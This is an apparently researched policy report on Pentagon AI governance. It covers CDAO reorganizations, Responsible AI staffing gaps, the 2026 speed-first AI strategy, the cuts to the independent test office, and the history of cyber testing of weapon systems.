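Safety standards are a process issue. CRS notes that civilian and military standards often differ, so a failure rate that is acceptable in a civilian product may be unacceptable in combat, or the other way around. A camera that misses one truck in 20 is good enough for counting city traffic, but a missed truck could kill a scout crew. A parcel company would reject a driverless van that breaks down on one trip in 50, but an army might accept it on a road under fire because the alternative is to send a driver. A program office therefore can't treat a vendor's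 civilian test results as proof that a system is fit for military use, even if the vendor reports them honestly.

CRS also described one firm rule on changes, in the department's directive on autonomy in weapons. A system covered by the directive had to repeat the weapons review after any change to its operating state. The vehicle detector only advises, so it would probably fall outside that rule.

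On acquisition, CRS cited an internal study from 2017. The department took 91 months on average to get from its first analysis of the options to a usable capability, whereas companies typically delivered software in six to nine months. The comparison is a little unfair, since the department's average presumably includes ships and aircraft. Maven is a better one. The department set it up in April 2017, and by December the team was fielding a prototype in combat. The department could evidently work at commercial speed when its leaders provided a special route, which suggests that the usual pace owes a lot to the usual rules. (Maven also saved time by skipping well-defined requirements, and its later managers paid for that.)

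CRS also treats data rights as an obstacle in the process. Companies regard intellectual property as their "life blood", in the words of one official, and complain that the department presses them for unlimited rights. The two sides' interests conflict because the rights that would let a program office hire a second company to retrain the detector are the same ones that let the first company charge for retraining.

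The personnel problem is partly due to pay, which lags well behind the private sector. Other reports that CRS cites attribute it to quality of life, or to technology workers' belief that they can achieve more outside government. Without the right experts, some observers expected military AI to arrive late or "lacking in appropriate safeguards and testing".

CRS describes cultural differences between the department and technology companies, some of which refused military work on ethical grounds. Google withdrew from Maven in 2018 after its employees objected. CRS also describes resistance inside the department, where AI upsets standard procedures and well-defined jobs. Maven staff encountered this because AI can disrupt people's work before they see any benefit. A CIA technology official doubted that senior leaders in a risk-averse culture would accept AI-generated analysis. CRS adds that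 the services might reject AI that threatened their favorite hardware or missions.

As evidence of this internal resistance, CRS cites a conversation with one Maven officer, a news article about the CIA official and a conversation with one think-tank researcher. All three people were well placed to know, but their accounts can't show how common the resistance is. CRS also didn't test other explanations, such as that an officer who protects a favorite aircraft may be trying to protect a budget.

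A larger problem with using this as evidence about AI risk is that CRS uses "culture" here to mean reluctance to use AI, and the habits that slow adoption could easily help risk management. For example, a commander who refuses to trust the detector's boxes until someone produces error rates for fog is slowing adoption, but is also doing what AI risk management requires.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) discussed how AI might change the size and makeup of the armed forces in a short June 2026 paper, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The paper suggests that carrying out Responsible AI may take dedicated people for testing, monitoring and governance throughout a system's life, and that this new demand may offset some of the jobs that AI saves. CRS does not estimate how many people would be needed, and it leaves Congress to ask what resources the work needs. The president requested $58.5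 billion for AI-related defense investments that year.

### An office that keeps moving

The department has reorganized or renamed its lead AI office three times since creating it in 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center began under the chief information officer, who oversees the department's computer systems. The center coordinated AI projects costing more than $15 million a year. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of its successor, CDAO, which would report directly to the deputy secretary. CDAO also absorbed three other organizations, which dealt with data, analytics and digital services.

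On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. Feinberg wrote in a memorandum that this was meant to unify AI strategy with development, bring research closer to deployment and streamline oversight. CRS called the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said it signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority". Supporters said the change would help bring AI from the laboratory to the battlefield.

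Neither side offers measurements, and Shanahan was defending the standing of an office he had founded. The closest precedent supports the critics. The Defense Innovation Unit once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said the arrangement "impeded its influence". Congress then required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary. CRS suggests that Congress could do the same for CDAO, or could ask GAO to study how different reporting lines affect the department's ability to field AI safely and quickly.

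*Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports the latest change, which took effect on November 13, 2026, and says existing programs will continue as before. The new name follows a September executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's redesigned website listed only its head and principal deputy. Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't confirm who directs the office's Maven program, and an anonymous source suggested that several other senior posts were vacant. The department may have filled these posts and prefer not to name the people in them. But program managers and members of Congress need to know whom to call with questions about AI risk.

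All the audits below concern the office under its old name.

### Who answers for what

In February 2022 the deputy secretary told CDAO and the Pentagon's administration office to issue a charter for CDAO by June 1 of that year. Two years after the deadline, the charter and its accompanying instruction were still drafts, according to the DoD Inspector General's November 2024 evaluation of how CDAO develops AI strategy and policy. Officials blamed the amount of coordination across the department and a shortage of people in the administration office to publish policies.

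The evaluators found over 60 official documents that still assigned duties to the four organizations that had merged into CDAO. The two drafts would absorb or cancel only six of them. A program manager looking up who was responsible for some aspect of AI could well have found the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which closed in 2022.

CDAO and the chief information officer also disagreed about "digital infrastructure", which CDAO was supposed to create for the whole department. The chief information officer was already responsible for information systems, and both offices worried that their duties overlapped. A program office that needed shared computers to retrain its detector could reasonably have asked either one.

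In its reply, CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. It objected that it had always followed written guidance for its AI strategy and that this guidance didn't need a formal signature. It also proposed a different explanation for uneven progress, the department's "organizationally siloed structure". The DoD Inspector General declined to include that explanation because the evaluation had looked at how CDAO writes policy and had collected no evidence on silos.

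That was the right decision for an auditor, and it helps explain why auditors write so little about culture. An evaluator can check the date on a charter or count the people in an office, but can't easily check whether offices are unwilling to share what they know. Auditors therefore tend to find that documents are missing and recommend producing them. The inspector general had also planned to examine how CDAO buys and develops AI for this evaluation, but set that aside to concentrate on policy. The warning that the department "may not be" getting the full benefits of AI is an inference from late paperwork, without evidence from any program.

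GAO had already asked for clearer roles in a March 2022 review of AI strategy and collaboration. The department accepted all seven of the review's recommendations and has completed six, including a method for reviewing the AI strategy each year and a roadmap for listing AI projects. The remaining recommendation is to issue guidance on what the services and other organizations should each do when they work together on AI.

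CDAO issued its charter in November 2024 but had not published the directive on roles by August 2025. The office was then moved under research and engineering, with an order to update the charter. In August 2026 officials were still coordinating both documents and estimated they would finish by April 2027, five years after GAO made the recommendation. The reorganization came too late to explain the first three years of delay, but it required changes to a charter that had taken almost that long to write.

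### A workforce nobody can count

The department can't say how many of its people could design a monitoring plan for a trained model. In a December 2023 review, GAO found that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce or the positions that require AI skills. The department had defined a set of AI work roles and named some occupations, such as computer scientist, whose members do AI work. But it hadn't assigned anyone to finish the job or set a deadline.

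Most of the remaining work was administrative. The department still had to add the new role codes to its personnel databases, set up a qualification program and update the workforce guidance. Until then, a service can't reliably look up which of its people can test a vision model, or whether it has 20 of them or 200. It may hire a contractor for work its own people could do, or assume that people with the right job title are experts when they have never trained a model.

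The department partly agreed with GAO's three recommendations. In its August 2024 plan, the department set dates of September 2026 for coding the roles and March 2027 for the wider work of identifying the workforce, and warned that it would need more money. GAO had heard nothing further by September 2025.

The review also shows that completing a recommendation may change little. In September 2023 the department issued a memorandum on common AI terms, which allowed GAO to close one of its 2022 recommendations. Yet the department's workforce plan for fiscal 2024 and 2025 still used both "innovation workforce" and "digital talent" for groups that include AI staff. No rule prevents consistent wording and it costs almost nothing, so habit seems a likelier explanation for this small failure than for most of the larger ones.

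### The Responsible AI division and its council

CDAO's Responsible AI Division was supposed to build trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring while removing policy barriers, its officials told GAO for the October 2026 report. CDAO's policy branch tests AI uses against existing rules to find gaps and safety problems. Another branch plans to gather lessons from across the department. GAO found that no department policy required this for AI purchases.

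A 2023 memorandum authorized ten Responsible AI positions, including one for an ethicist. By February 2026 the division had filled three, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the full GAO report, adds that CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring that followed the office's move under research and engineering.

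If three people split the 378 reported AI uses evenly, each would have 126, and even doing nothing else for 220 working days a year, they could spend less than two days on each use. Ten people could spend almost six. Neither would be enough to examine a targeting system properly. The department never meant the division to do that, since the services carry out the work themselves, but they depend on the division for guidance and tools, and three people can't produce much of either.

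As of April 2026, almost four years into the 2022 Responsible AI plan, CDAO's records listed 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort (45 percent) as incomplete. This percentage is a rough measure because it counts easy and hard tasks equally. One of the first lines of effort completed was for each service and agency to name a Responsible AI lead.

The Responsible AI Working Council, which dates from May 2021, is the main forum for coordinating this work. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that officials from four components (the department's term for its services, agencies and commands) told GAO that collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work from the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to get examples from others while setting up its own governance.

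CDAO officials attributed the gap to other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk management. People seem to have neglected one kind of AI risk work partly to do another, which fits a staff shortage better than indifference. GAO noted that the council still has no charter setting out roles or how often it meets, and warned that it could lapse again. A charter would make a lapse easier to notice, but it wouldn't give the three people who prepare the meetings more time to do so.

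GAO recommended that CDAO write the charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out the earlier recommendations on collaboration and the workforce, which were still open in May 2026.

### Ten AI uses under survey

GAO also surveyed ten components and asked each about a single AI use. The ten were the five military services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the counts:

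| What GAO asked about | Result among the ten |
|---|---|
| Guidance that sets up an oversight body | 9 had it or had begun it |
| Guidance that sets up oversight activities | 7 had taken steps |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Operational risks of the chosen use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said there were none |

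Oversight bodies were more common than matching requirements, as expected if policy reaches headquarters more easily than it reaches specifications. But a component that answered "none" may still have had relevant requirements. An engineer who has written "The detector shall find 90 percent of trucks" has met part of what the department means by reliable AI, but may not think of it as a Responsible AI requirement. The four components that had identified no operational risks are harder to excuse, because almost any AI in military use has some. Most likely, nobody had looked, or the person answering hadn't heard of the results.

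The answers on monitoring are the most direct evidence on whether military engineers consider a system finished at delivery. Seven of ten expected monitoring to continue, which is encouraging, though that doesn't mean it has been funded. The three that didn't know may have had a plan, but if so, the people the component picked to answer GAO didn't know about it.

GAO warned that the ten cases can't represent the whole department. The components answered the survey between June 12 and August 14, 2025. It closed on the day Feinberg moved CDAO and months before the January 2026 strategy put more weight on speed, so practice may have improved or worsened since.

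In written comments, the Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where much military AI runs, so Marines couldn't use them there whatever their attitude to risk. The Air Force said that companies' proprietary models gave it too little insight into their data, algorithms or characteristics. That problem goes back to what the Air Force's contracts required.

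### What acquisition staff say

These audits mostly record the views of headquarters. *One Small Step for Space Acquisition Doctrine* (2025), an article in the *Defense Acquisition Research Journal*, reports a survey of acquisition professionals, conducted to collect good practices for a written Space Force doctrine. Of the 45 respondents, 20 were at the level of major or below and 24 were above it. Thirty-one had worked in at least three acquisition organizations, so most could compare one office with another.

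Most of the questions covered other matters, such as whether an organization uses commercial parts. Question 18 asked respondents to explain the documented policies, "or lack thereof", that help or hamper the use of modern tools, such as AI and flexible funding, in their acquisition processes.

The researchers had two language models, ChatGPT 4.0 and Claude Opus, classify the written answers as positive, neutral or negative and identify themes. ChatGPT rated 70 percent of the response to Question 18 as negative and Claude rated 63 percent. The average, 67 percent, was the highest for any question, compared with 22 percent for the whole survey. The models' ratings differed much more on some other questions, such as Question 13, where ChatGPT rated 20 percent negative and Claude 49 percent. The researchers reran the three questions with the widest gaps, and two of the gaps stayed wide. The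 closer agreement on Question 18 makes its result more believable, although both models could have made the same mistake.

From the models' lists, the researchers drew five barriers:

- rigid acquisition processes, with policies that get in the way of new methods
- outdated computer systems
- too little knowledge of AI, and too little guidance on it
- limited flexibility in funding
- a risk-averse culture that resists change and difficult conversations

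A list of themes shows that a subject came up, but not how many people raised it. The answers also conflicted. Some respondents said flexible funding and supportive policies helped them, while others complained of rigidity. One respondent wrote that the department's main acquisition instruction "is great" and that problems arise when people are unfamiliar with acquisition in general or with the system they are developing. If so, some of the perceived rigidity may come from a lack of training, since people who don't know which exceptions the rules allow will think the rules are stricter than they are.

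Culture is one of the five barriers. Yet when the researchers considered how to use these answers in a doctrine, they proposed summarizing the positive and negative themes together under "culture". Their draft text would have the Space Force support its buyers with education, flexible tools, easier approval of computer systems and flexible funding. Someone who read only the heading would conclude that acquisition staff had blamed culture, when a senior official could change most of what they had described with a memorandum or a budget line.

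The survey provides less evidence about AI risk than its subject suggests. Question 18 is about tools that make buying more efficient, such as a program that drafts contract documents, and barely covers AI inside a weapon. Its wording also makes people more likely to name policies, because it asks about policies. The researchers didn't compare junior and senior staff, who might disagree about who is avoiding difficult conversations. They also cautioned that the survey may have reached only some of the 15 organizations that buy national security space systems.

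### Separating habit from other causes

None of this work examined engineering culture directly, for example by reading test reports or checking who signed a release. The findings can still be sorted by the cause each fits best, with a note on what further evidence would make habit the better explanation.

| Finding | Likeliest cause | What would point to habit instead |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60 documents assigned to defunct organizations | Unsettled authority and too few policy staff | Offices that keep using the old documents after new ones replace them |
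| No count of the AI workforce | Nobody had the job of finishing it | Offices that leave positions uncoded once someone is in charge |
| Seven of ten Responsible AI posts vacant | Staffing, held up by a restructuring | Vacancies that outlast the restructuring |
| A council that stopped meeting | Competing work and no charter | Another lapse with a charter and a full staff |
| Four AI uses with no matching requirements | Vague guidance, or different terms | Managers who knew the tenets, had help and still left them out |
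| Resistance to AI among Maven's users | Habit, or no visible benefit | Resistance that continues after users have seen the benefit |

Missing staff, authority and guidance explain most of the table, but those gaps also need explaining. If each of the seven vacant posts cost $300,000 a year, a generous guess, filling them all would cost $2.1 million, or about one dollar in every 28,000 of the AI investment requested for fiscal 2027. The department could afford that, and CDAO attributed the vacancies to the restructuring, without mentioning a lack of money or applicants. Whoever controls hiring during the restructuring has left the posts vacant. A few senior officials set that priority, and they could do the same in a department whose engineers had excellent habits.

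## Faster fielding and reduced independent testing

Suppose testers try the vehicle detector in snow three weeks before a scout unit deploys with it. The detector finds 70 percent of the trucks instead of the required 90 percent, and retraining it would take two months. Several people could act on that result, but they have different powers and different reasons to use them.

| Person | Power over the release | What usually earns credit |
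|---|---|---|
| Service tester | Reports the result but can't stop the release | Thorough, accurate tests |
| Program manager | Can restrict the detector to snow-free areas, retrain it or ask for a later date | Delivering on time and within budget |
| Portfolio acquisition executive | Can move the date or relax the snow requirement | Fast delivery across many programs |
| DOT&E | Can report the problem to the secretary and Congress, if it oversees the program | Finding faults that others missed |
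| Unit commander | Can order crews to switch the boxes off | Completing the mission and bringing the crews home |

The safety standard would require an official to sign for the risk of mislabeling a tractor, but probably not for the risk of missing enemy trucks. So unless the manager or the executive acts, the detector will ship on schedule without anyone having formally accepted the 70 percent. The commander, who has the most to lose, may never see the test report.

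Timing matters as much as authority. The manager could have ordered the retraining four months before the deployment without asking anyone for a new date, but with three weeks left, the manager has to persuade a superior to delay the deployment and disappoint the unit.

### The acquisition overhaul

On November 7, 2025, Secretary Hegseth told an audience of military leaders and defense executives, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Acquisition risk is roughly the chance that a program costs too much, runs late or fails. Operational risk is the chance that troops are defeated or killed because of the equipment they have or lack.

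Hegseth also offered to buy "the 85% solution" and improve it later, according to Inside Defense's *Hegseth warns defense companies to get on board with major acquisition transformation*. For the detector, that could mean a version that works well in clear weather and turns itself off in snow, which is a useful partial product. It could also mean a version that is right 85 percent of the time but gives no sign of when it is wrong, which could be worse than having no detector.

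In the *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of the same month, the Department of Defense says it wants a "mandate to accept more risk" and a move from "a culture of compliance to one of speed and execution". Most of the measures, though, change who reports to whom and what people are paid for. Portfolio acquisition executives will directly supervise specialists in contracting, testing and systems engineering. Technical warrant holders, the experts who must approve a design, will answer to program leaders and help reduce the testing needed for certification. The department complains that there are too many warrant holders without enough expertise, and that they have caused delays and cost overruns.

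An engineer who reports to the person responsible for the delivery date will find it harder to delay delivery. A draft memorandum quoted by The Washington Times (2025) called for placing "accountable decision makers as close as possible to program execution". Those people know the program best, but they also have the most at stake in its schedule. If the new authority extends to operational testers, it would weaken the separation that lets them withhold test data and report bad news.

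The department also plans to ask Congress for ways to fund bonuses for program managers who take risks "that result in successful outcomes". If skipping the snow test carries a one in five chance of a serious failure, four out of five managers who skip it will still have a successful outcome. A manager who runs the test, finds the fault and delivers two months late has prevented a failure that nobody will see. The scheme could correct for this by basing bonuses on what managers knew when they made the decision, but that takes more work than checking whether the product was delivered.

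Other parts of the strategy could make testing more rigorous. The department promises better test ranges and equipment, more people to carry out tests, and rigorous readiness assessments. It also wants program managers to stay in their jobs longer, which should help with AI because a manager who expects to still be there when the detector is first used in winter has more reason to pay for the snow test.

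The effect could be smaller than the language suggests. Schwartz (2026), an acquisition specialist, points out that the ideas are not new. The department had already tried longer tenures and portfolio management, and Congress had written the new executive role into the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act. The change of command has begun, however. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF puts acquisition on wartime footing* lists five officials who took on the new role immediately, including those in charge of fighters and weapons.

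### The January 2026 AI strategy

Two months later Hegseth signed a six-page strategy that applies the same reasoning to AI. In it, the Department of War (2026) says that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a system's behavior matches what people intend. The strategy contains no estimate of either risk, and the balance surely differs between a tool that summarizes email and one that recommends targets.

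Its main deadlines and orders are these:

- Vendors' latest models are to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and the ability to do this becomes a "primary procurement criterion".
- Seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader, must give a first demonstration to users within six months, which meant by July 9, 2026. They include Agent Network and GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial models.
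- CDAO must measure how fast the projects deploy, rank a wider group of AI efforts by "speed and impact", and track how much people use each system. Decisions on future funding will rest mainly on the measures of usage and mission impact.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute.

The memorandum lists test and evaluation, certification and authorities to operate among the sources of "blockers". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which Hegseth said the department now treats barriers in these areas as "operational risks".

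The board's power matters because most of the department's AI-specific safeguards are policy, not law. The board can't waive operational and live-fire testing for major programs, which Congress requires by statute. But it could waive the rules in Manual 5000.101, a department document, on withheld test data, retraining triggers and monitoring, unless some statute separately requires them. A program office that finds the independent test set inconvenient can now appeal to the board every month. The board could also do a lot of good, for instance by ending a duplicate security review that adds months and finds nothing. The memorandum gives no criteria for distinguishing useful safeguards from wasteful requirements.

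Serious testing is possible in thirty days if testers already have withheld test cases and software to run them. They can then compare a new model with the old one in a few days and spend the rest of the month on trials with users. If they start from nothing when the model comes out, they will probably spend the month writing the test plan. The deadline therefore makes it more important to build test tools in advance, but the memorandum assigns no one to build them.

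The strategy also changes what "Responsible AI" means. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", it rules out models whose "ideological 'tuning'" interferes with truthful answers and models whose usage policies might limit lawful military applications. CDAO had 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity", and the acquisition office had 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

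A commander has a legitimate interest in a model that answers truthfully and doesn't refuse a lawful order because of a vendor's rule, but both points mainly concern chatbots and similar products. The new section would require almost nothing of the vehicle detector, far less than the 2020 principles do. The memorandum doesn't repeal those principles, but it orders CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new directives, so a program manager could reasonably wonder how far the principles still apply.

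### Why the department wants speed

The argument for accepting more risk starts from the fact that late delivery can also cause deaths. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says that when the United States had an uncontested technological lead, the worst dangers in acquisition were overspending and moving faster than the services could absorb. It says falling behind is now the larger danger because China is producing missiles, ships and drones quickly. The Senate Appropriations Committee shares some of this view. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that military operations in 2026 exposed "the lagging pace of acquisitions".

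The argument holds when waiting for a test would lead to more casualties than the test would prevent. As a rough example, suppose the detector would spare scout units two casualties a month, but has a 20 percent chance of a serious hidden fault that would cause 12 casualties before anyone noticed. A two-month test would find the fault, if there is one, 80 percent of the time. Waiting for the test would lead to 2 × 2, or 4, casualties that the detector would have prevented. The test would prevent 0.2 × 0.8 × 12, or about 1.9, on average. On these figures the department should skip the test and field the detector.

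Suppose testers can instead run a two-week test that finds the fault 60 percent of the time. The delay leads to 1 casualty, and the test prevents 0.2 × 0.6 × 12, or about 1.4, so it is worth doing even in a war. Both calculations leave out the time needed to fix the fault. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a short test can be worth more than a thorough one when delaying a working product causes harm. The answer also depends on the 20 percent chance of a fault, which someone has to know enough about the detector to estimate. If that chance were 50 percent, the two-month test would be worth the wait as well.

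Early use can also reveal faults that testers would miss. A hundred vehicles that each pass ten trucks a day would expose the detector to 1,000 trucks daily, over three times the 299 in the trial. Crews would meet unusual loads, lighting and camouflage that no one had thought to test. The Army might have saved a lot of money on its headset program if soldiers had rejected a few dozen units before it had nearly 10,000.

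Crews would notice some faults much more easily than others, though. They would see a box drawn around a haystack, but if the system missed a truck, they might never learn it was there. Field use can replace some testing only where the program saves recordings, pays someone to check them and can quickly withdraw a bad version. Three of the ten components in GAO's survey didn't know whether they would monitor their system's outputs after deployment.

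Much of the disagreement arises because people have different risks in mind. Paying two companies to build rival detectors, knowing that one will probably fail, raises acquisition risk but gets a good detector to the troops sooner. So does starting production before the paperwork is complete. Fielding a detector that nobody has tried in snow also looks like acquisition risk on a program chart, but the scout crew bears it. Hegseth's trade makes sense for the first two risks, but the third only moves risk from the program office to the crew.

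### A smaller test office

DOT&E exists partly to catch the second kind of risk. According to the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals that included rifle malfunctions in Vietnam, and made it independent of the services and able to report directly to the secretary and Congress. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. GAO published a review of the results in June 2026.

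| Authorized civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The area figures come from GAO's data. The other posts include the director's front office and, apparently, two directorates that the reorganization closed.

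These numbers count the posts the office is authorized to fill, not the people it employs. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time of the order. The cut to 30 therefore removed 96 posts, at least 76 of them filled. Likewise, the later figure of 45 is the number of civilians the office may employ, not the number who have arrived. The totals also exclude military staff and contractors, and Hegseth's memorandum ended contractor support within seven days.

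The scout vehicle would belong to the land warfare area, which lost 15 of its 19 posts and had regained only one by January 2026. Cyber assessment is almost back to its previous size. One of the closed directorates handled policy and emerging technologies and was the most obvious place for work on AI test methods.

DOT&E's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had ranged from 237 to 266 over the previous four years. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, and others because the department had canceled them or merged them with other programs. Those removals may have done no harm. DOT&E removed others because it decided they no longer needed its oversight, and the staff shortage may have influenced that decision. Even with the shorter list, the number of programs per authorized civilian post rose from about 2.1 to about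 3.8.

DOT&E oversees few of the department's rapid prototyping and fielding programs, known as middle-tier programs. As of February 2026, its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active ones, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work. For the other 95 or so, the service running the program largely judges its own tests. Action officers, the staff who assess individual programs, told GAO that the services could use the middle-tier pathway to avoid some operational and live-fire testing.

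The office used to have deputy directors from the Senior Executive Service, who ranked roughly with two-star generals. Military Times reports that the reorganization gave their duties to lower-ranking action officers on top of their existing work. An action officer who wants to delay a general's program now has fewer colleagues of the general's rank to turn to. Staff also lost access to a contractor's central store of test data for about two months, and some had trouble finding secure rooms for classified work.

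Hegseth described the lost functions as redundant and estimated that cutting them would save over $300 million a year. The November strategy argues that the department should have fewer "bureaucratic test managers" and more actual testers, with the services overseeing most of their own programs. If the savings paid for testers and ranges, the department could have more evidence about its weapons. But even at $250,000 each, cutting 96 posts would save only $24 million, so most of the $300 million would have to come from contractor support and other spending. In August 2026 members of Congress were still asking who had produced the estimate.

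GAO found a greater risk that troops will receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify a faulty system that had reached the field because of the cuts. Its evidence came largely from the action officers, who know the work best but also have an interest in the size of their office. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, since the period was roughly a year and the people who would normally document such a case have left.

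### The response from critics and Congress

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, call the removal of non-statutory barriers "long overdue" but object that the department hasn't built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. On May 1, 2026, the department increased the number of frontier AI vendors approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it did not expand its evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity to match.

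Kane and Chaudhry argue that the 30-day deadline could defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model if no one has mapped its failures, and then stop using it. Their argument is plausible, though their article also warns that officers will defer too readily to fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. Testing helps with both problems by showing operators when to rely on the model. To show that models are unreliable, Kane and Chaudhry cite an April 2025 benchmark on which models gave false answers to 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Current models would probably do better, but only testing can show how much better they do on military tasks.

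A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, made assurance one of four pillars of national security AI and called for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Kane and Chaudhry point out that it assigned no office or money to this work, while repeating the demand for deployment within a month. A manager would therefore have to meet a deployment deadline without having to satisfy any office about assurance.

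They also report that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating the pace-setting projects and gave no account of their status. The department had announced the launch of one project, Agent Network, in June, but that announcement does not show that the project was demonstrated with users. The missed deadline suggests that testing was not the only thing slowing AI down, since the projects had the secretary's backing and a board ready to waive requirements.

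In Congress, the argument has centered on DOT&E. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross sent Hegseth 26 questions on August 12, 2026, including whether the staff cuts had caused the removals from the oversight list. They cited a section of the fiscal 2026 authorization act that requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. The department also owed Congress a report on how the reorganization had affected testing. The report was due within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act, but the department had not delivered it by May.

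By July 31 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, as Terrill (2026) also reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of any report with restricted contents, and the lawmakers say Congress always intended the public to have that version too. POGO, a watchdog group, has archived copies. The removal matters for AI because program offices could use such reports to learn from one another's failures, and the department has few other ways to share those lessons.

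Lawmakers have responded through the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets both chambers' versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8, 2026, ahead of the final votes. Section 212 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) covers DOT&E's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. An earlier House version, listed by Bill Sponsor, had a section on the deputy directors, but the section's title did not mention the reports, so negotiators may have added the provision on their availability after the reports disappeared.

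Section 217 concerns a repository for test data, another need GAO had raised, and section 218 revises an alternative testing pathway for certain programs. Senior deputies could argue with generals on more equal terms, and a repository could keep DOT&E from going another two months without data. The office would still need more action officers to read the data and visit the tests, and it cannot hire them without positions and funding.

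## How cyber testing became part of weapons acquisition

Cyber assessment has come closer than any other part of DOT&E to recovering from the 2025 cuts, but cyber testing was not always such a priority. Until about 2014, a program office could fill a ship or a missile with computers and leave protection against hackers to the people who ran the department's networks.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review for the Senate Armed Services Committee, reports that warnings about attacks on computers inside physical equipment went back to at least 1991. The department had maintained cybersecurity policies for decades, but it concentrated on networks and business systems such as accounting. Test officials told GAO that many people in the department didn't believe cybersecurity applied to weapons.

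The Defense Department's main requirements manual did not tell programs to consider cyberattacks in their "key performance parameters", the most important requirements a system must meet. Many weapons therefore started with no high-level cyber requirement, and program offices tried to avoid cyber tests by arguing that they had no requirement to test against. Because there were few tests, there were also few findings that might have persuaded someone to add a cyber requirement.

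### What testers found from 2012 to 2017

GAO read test reports on selected weapons under development and interviewed staff from nine program offices. It found that nearly all the major programs that went through operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had mission-critical vulnerabilities, weaknesses that could let an adversary disrupt the mission. DOT&E described the same pattern in its annual report for 2017.

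Cyber tests found problems that an engineer reading the design documents would have missed. In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. A test official cautioned GAO against reading much into such times, since a determined adversary could work for months. The reports of how operators responded are more revealing. One test team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. Another briefly shut a system down, and the operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed anyway. A third system had an alarm that detected the testers, but it was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it.

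The tests probably missed many vulnerabilities. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. Testers generally imitated attackers of low to moderate skill, and in one case they couldn't test a contractor's corporate network even though the weapon relied on it. But GAO's findings describe each weapon at the time of its test, and the programs could still fix the faults before fielding.

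At least one program made little use of that chance. Testers returned to a system with 20 known vulnerabilities, found that the program had corrected only one, and used the others to take control again. Program officials said they had identified a solution but hadn't implemented it, and they blamed contractor error. In another test, the team exploited ten vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had already reported. GAO gives no average repair rate, so one in 20 may be an extreme case.

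Weapons programs have some good reasons for slow repairs. One program was supposed to install software patches within 21 days of release, but fully testing a patch could take months, because a bad patch in an aircraft or missile could be catastrophic. If a supplier releases a patch every month and each takes three months to test, the fielded weapon will always be about three patches behind.

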